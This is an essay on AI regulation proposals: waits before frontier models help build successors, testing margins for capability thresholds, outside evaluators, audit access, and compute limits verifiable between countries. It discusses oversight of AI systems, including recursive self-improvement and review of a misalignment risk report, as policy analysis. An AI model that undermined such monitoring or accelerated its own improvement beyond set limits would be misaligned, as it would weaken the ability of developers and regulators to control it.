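Amodei has proposed a company-wide rule that restricts inference by its purpose. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, says that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Amodei suggests that a law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models increasingly quickly.

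The difference between a 14-day wait and a 90-day one is large at the current pace of model development. Anthropic's record of its base models includes unreleased ones from August, September and November. A wait of 60 to 90 days would be about as long as the gaps between them, so a model might be obsolete before it was allowed to do any AI research. A 14-day wait would let it do that research for most of the time before the next model. In either case, someone would have to check what the model was working on, which would be hard because an agent improving training software looks much like one writing code for a customer.

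Liability is another rule that applies to a company at every stage. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they have complied with safety law. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but both think liability is not enough by itself. A court normally awards damages after the harm has happened, which is little use against a catastrophe.

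### Measuring capability in time

A capability threshold has to allow for progress between tests. If developers test every few months, a model can pass the threshold and keep improving until the next test. The limit therefore has to sit below the dangerous level by at least

margin = gain per month × months between tests

Anthropic's unreleased models gained 10.5 points on its capability index between August and November, or about 3.5 a month. At that rate, monthly tests would need a margin of 3.5 points, and quarterly tests would need 10.5. Testing saved weights during each run would reduce the margin needed. But a margin based on past progress would be unsafe if abilities changed as suddenly as Anthropic warns they might.

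The test also has to specify how much inference the model may use. In AISI's hacking exercises, increasing the token budget lengthened the tasks the best models could complete from about 2 hours to 14. If a law set the threshold at 8 hours, whether the same weights were legal would depend on the budget used in the test. A regulator would have to test at the largest budget anyone was likely to use, and test again when better scaffolding appeared.

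Safety documents can be ready before a run begins, so they avoid some of this delay, but whoever writes them still has to predict what the run will produce. Company-based rules can apply even earlier, since a regulator can look up a company's spending without knowing anything about its models. The regulator can then easily tell which companies must submit to inspection, but not which run to stop.

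### Who holds the evidence

Under all four proposals, the developer would hold most of the evidence at first, because it trains the model, chooses many of the tests and keeps the records of what went wrong. OpenAI's dissent report is a useful check on careless reasoning, but a colleague writes it and executives decide how to respond. OpenAI also wants auditors to have enough access to verify the documents.

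An outside review of Anthropic's August report shows how limited a check can be without that access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only the report. They could judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its evidence, but they couldn't check the evidence. Anthropic could also veto or redact the review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions, but a company with those rights could block or cut a review it disliked.

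Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside each company, with access similar to that of employees, as bank supervisors sometimes have. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished models. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. This would do much to solve the problem of evidence, but the role he describes does not include the power to stop a training run.

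Even with full access, people may disagree about how much evidence is enough. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that this would take many years of slower development. Because the United States' lead over China is much shorter, he thinks slowing down for that long would probably require an international agreement. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate one.

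A demanding safety-case rule would amount to a pause of many years if Lifland is right, because no developer could meet it, but developers could meet it after a modest delay if Amodei is right. A company that shares Amodei's view and judges its own safety case will tend to find it adequate.

### What a limit on pretraining compute still offers

A compute limit on pretraining avoids that argument because it applies equally to developers who think their models are safe. A company can calculate in advance how much compute a training run will use, in FLOP, so a regulator can refuse permission before any dangerous weights exist, without testing a model or reading the developer's account of the risks.

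This matters most between countries. American and Chinese officials are unlikely to accept assurances from each other's companies that their models are well aligned. Each side could more easily agree to let the other count its chips and check how they are used, which would reveal less about the models.

*Close the gates to an inhuman future* (2023) proposes hard national and international limits on the computation used to train and run neural networks, with security features in the hardware to verify them. Such limits could cover RL and inference as well as pretraining, without anyone having to assess a model's behaviour.

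An inspector would learn very little from a company's total inference, though. A cap on that total low enough to prevent OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project would also shut down a large chat service. The limit would therefore have to apply to each task or group of agents, and an inspector would again have to find out what the chips were doing.
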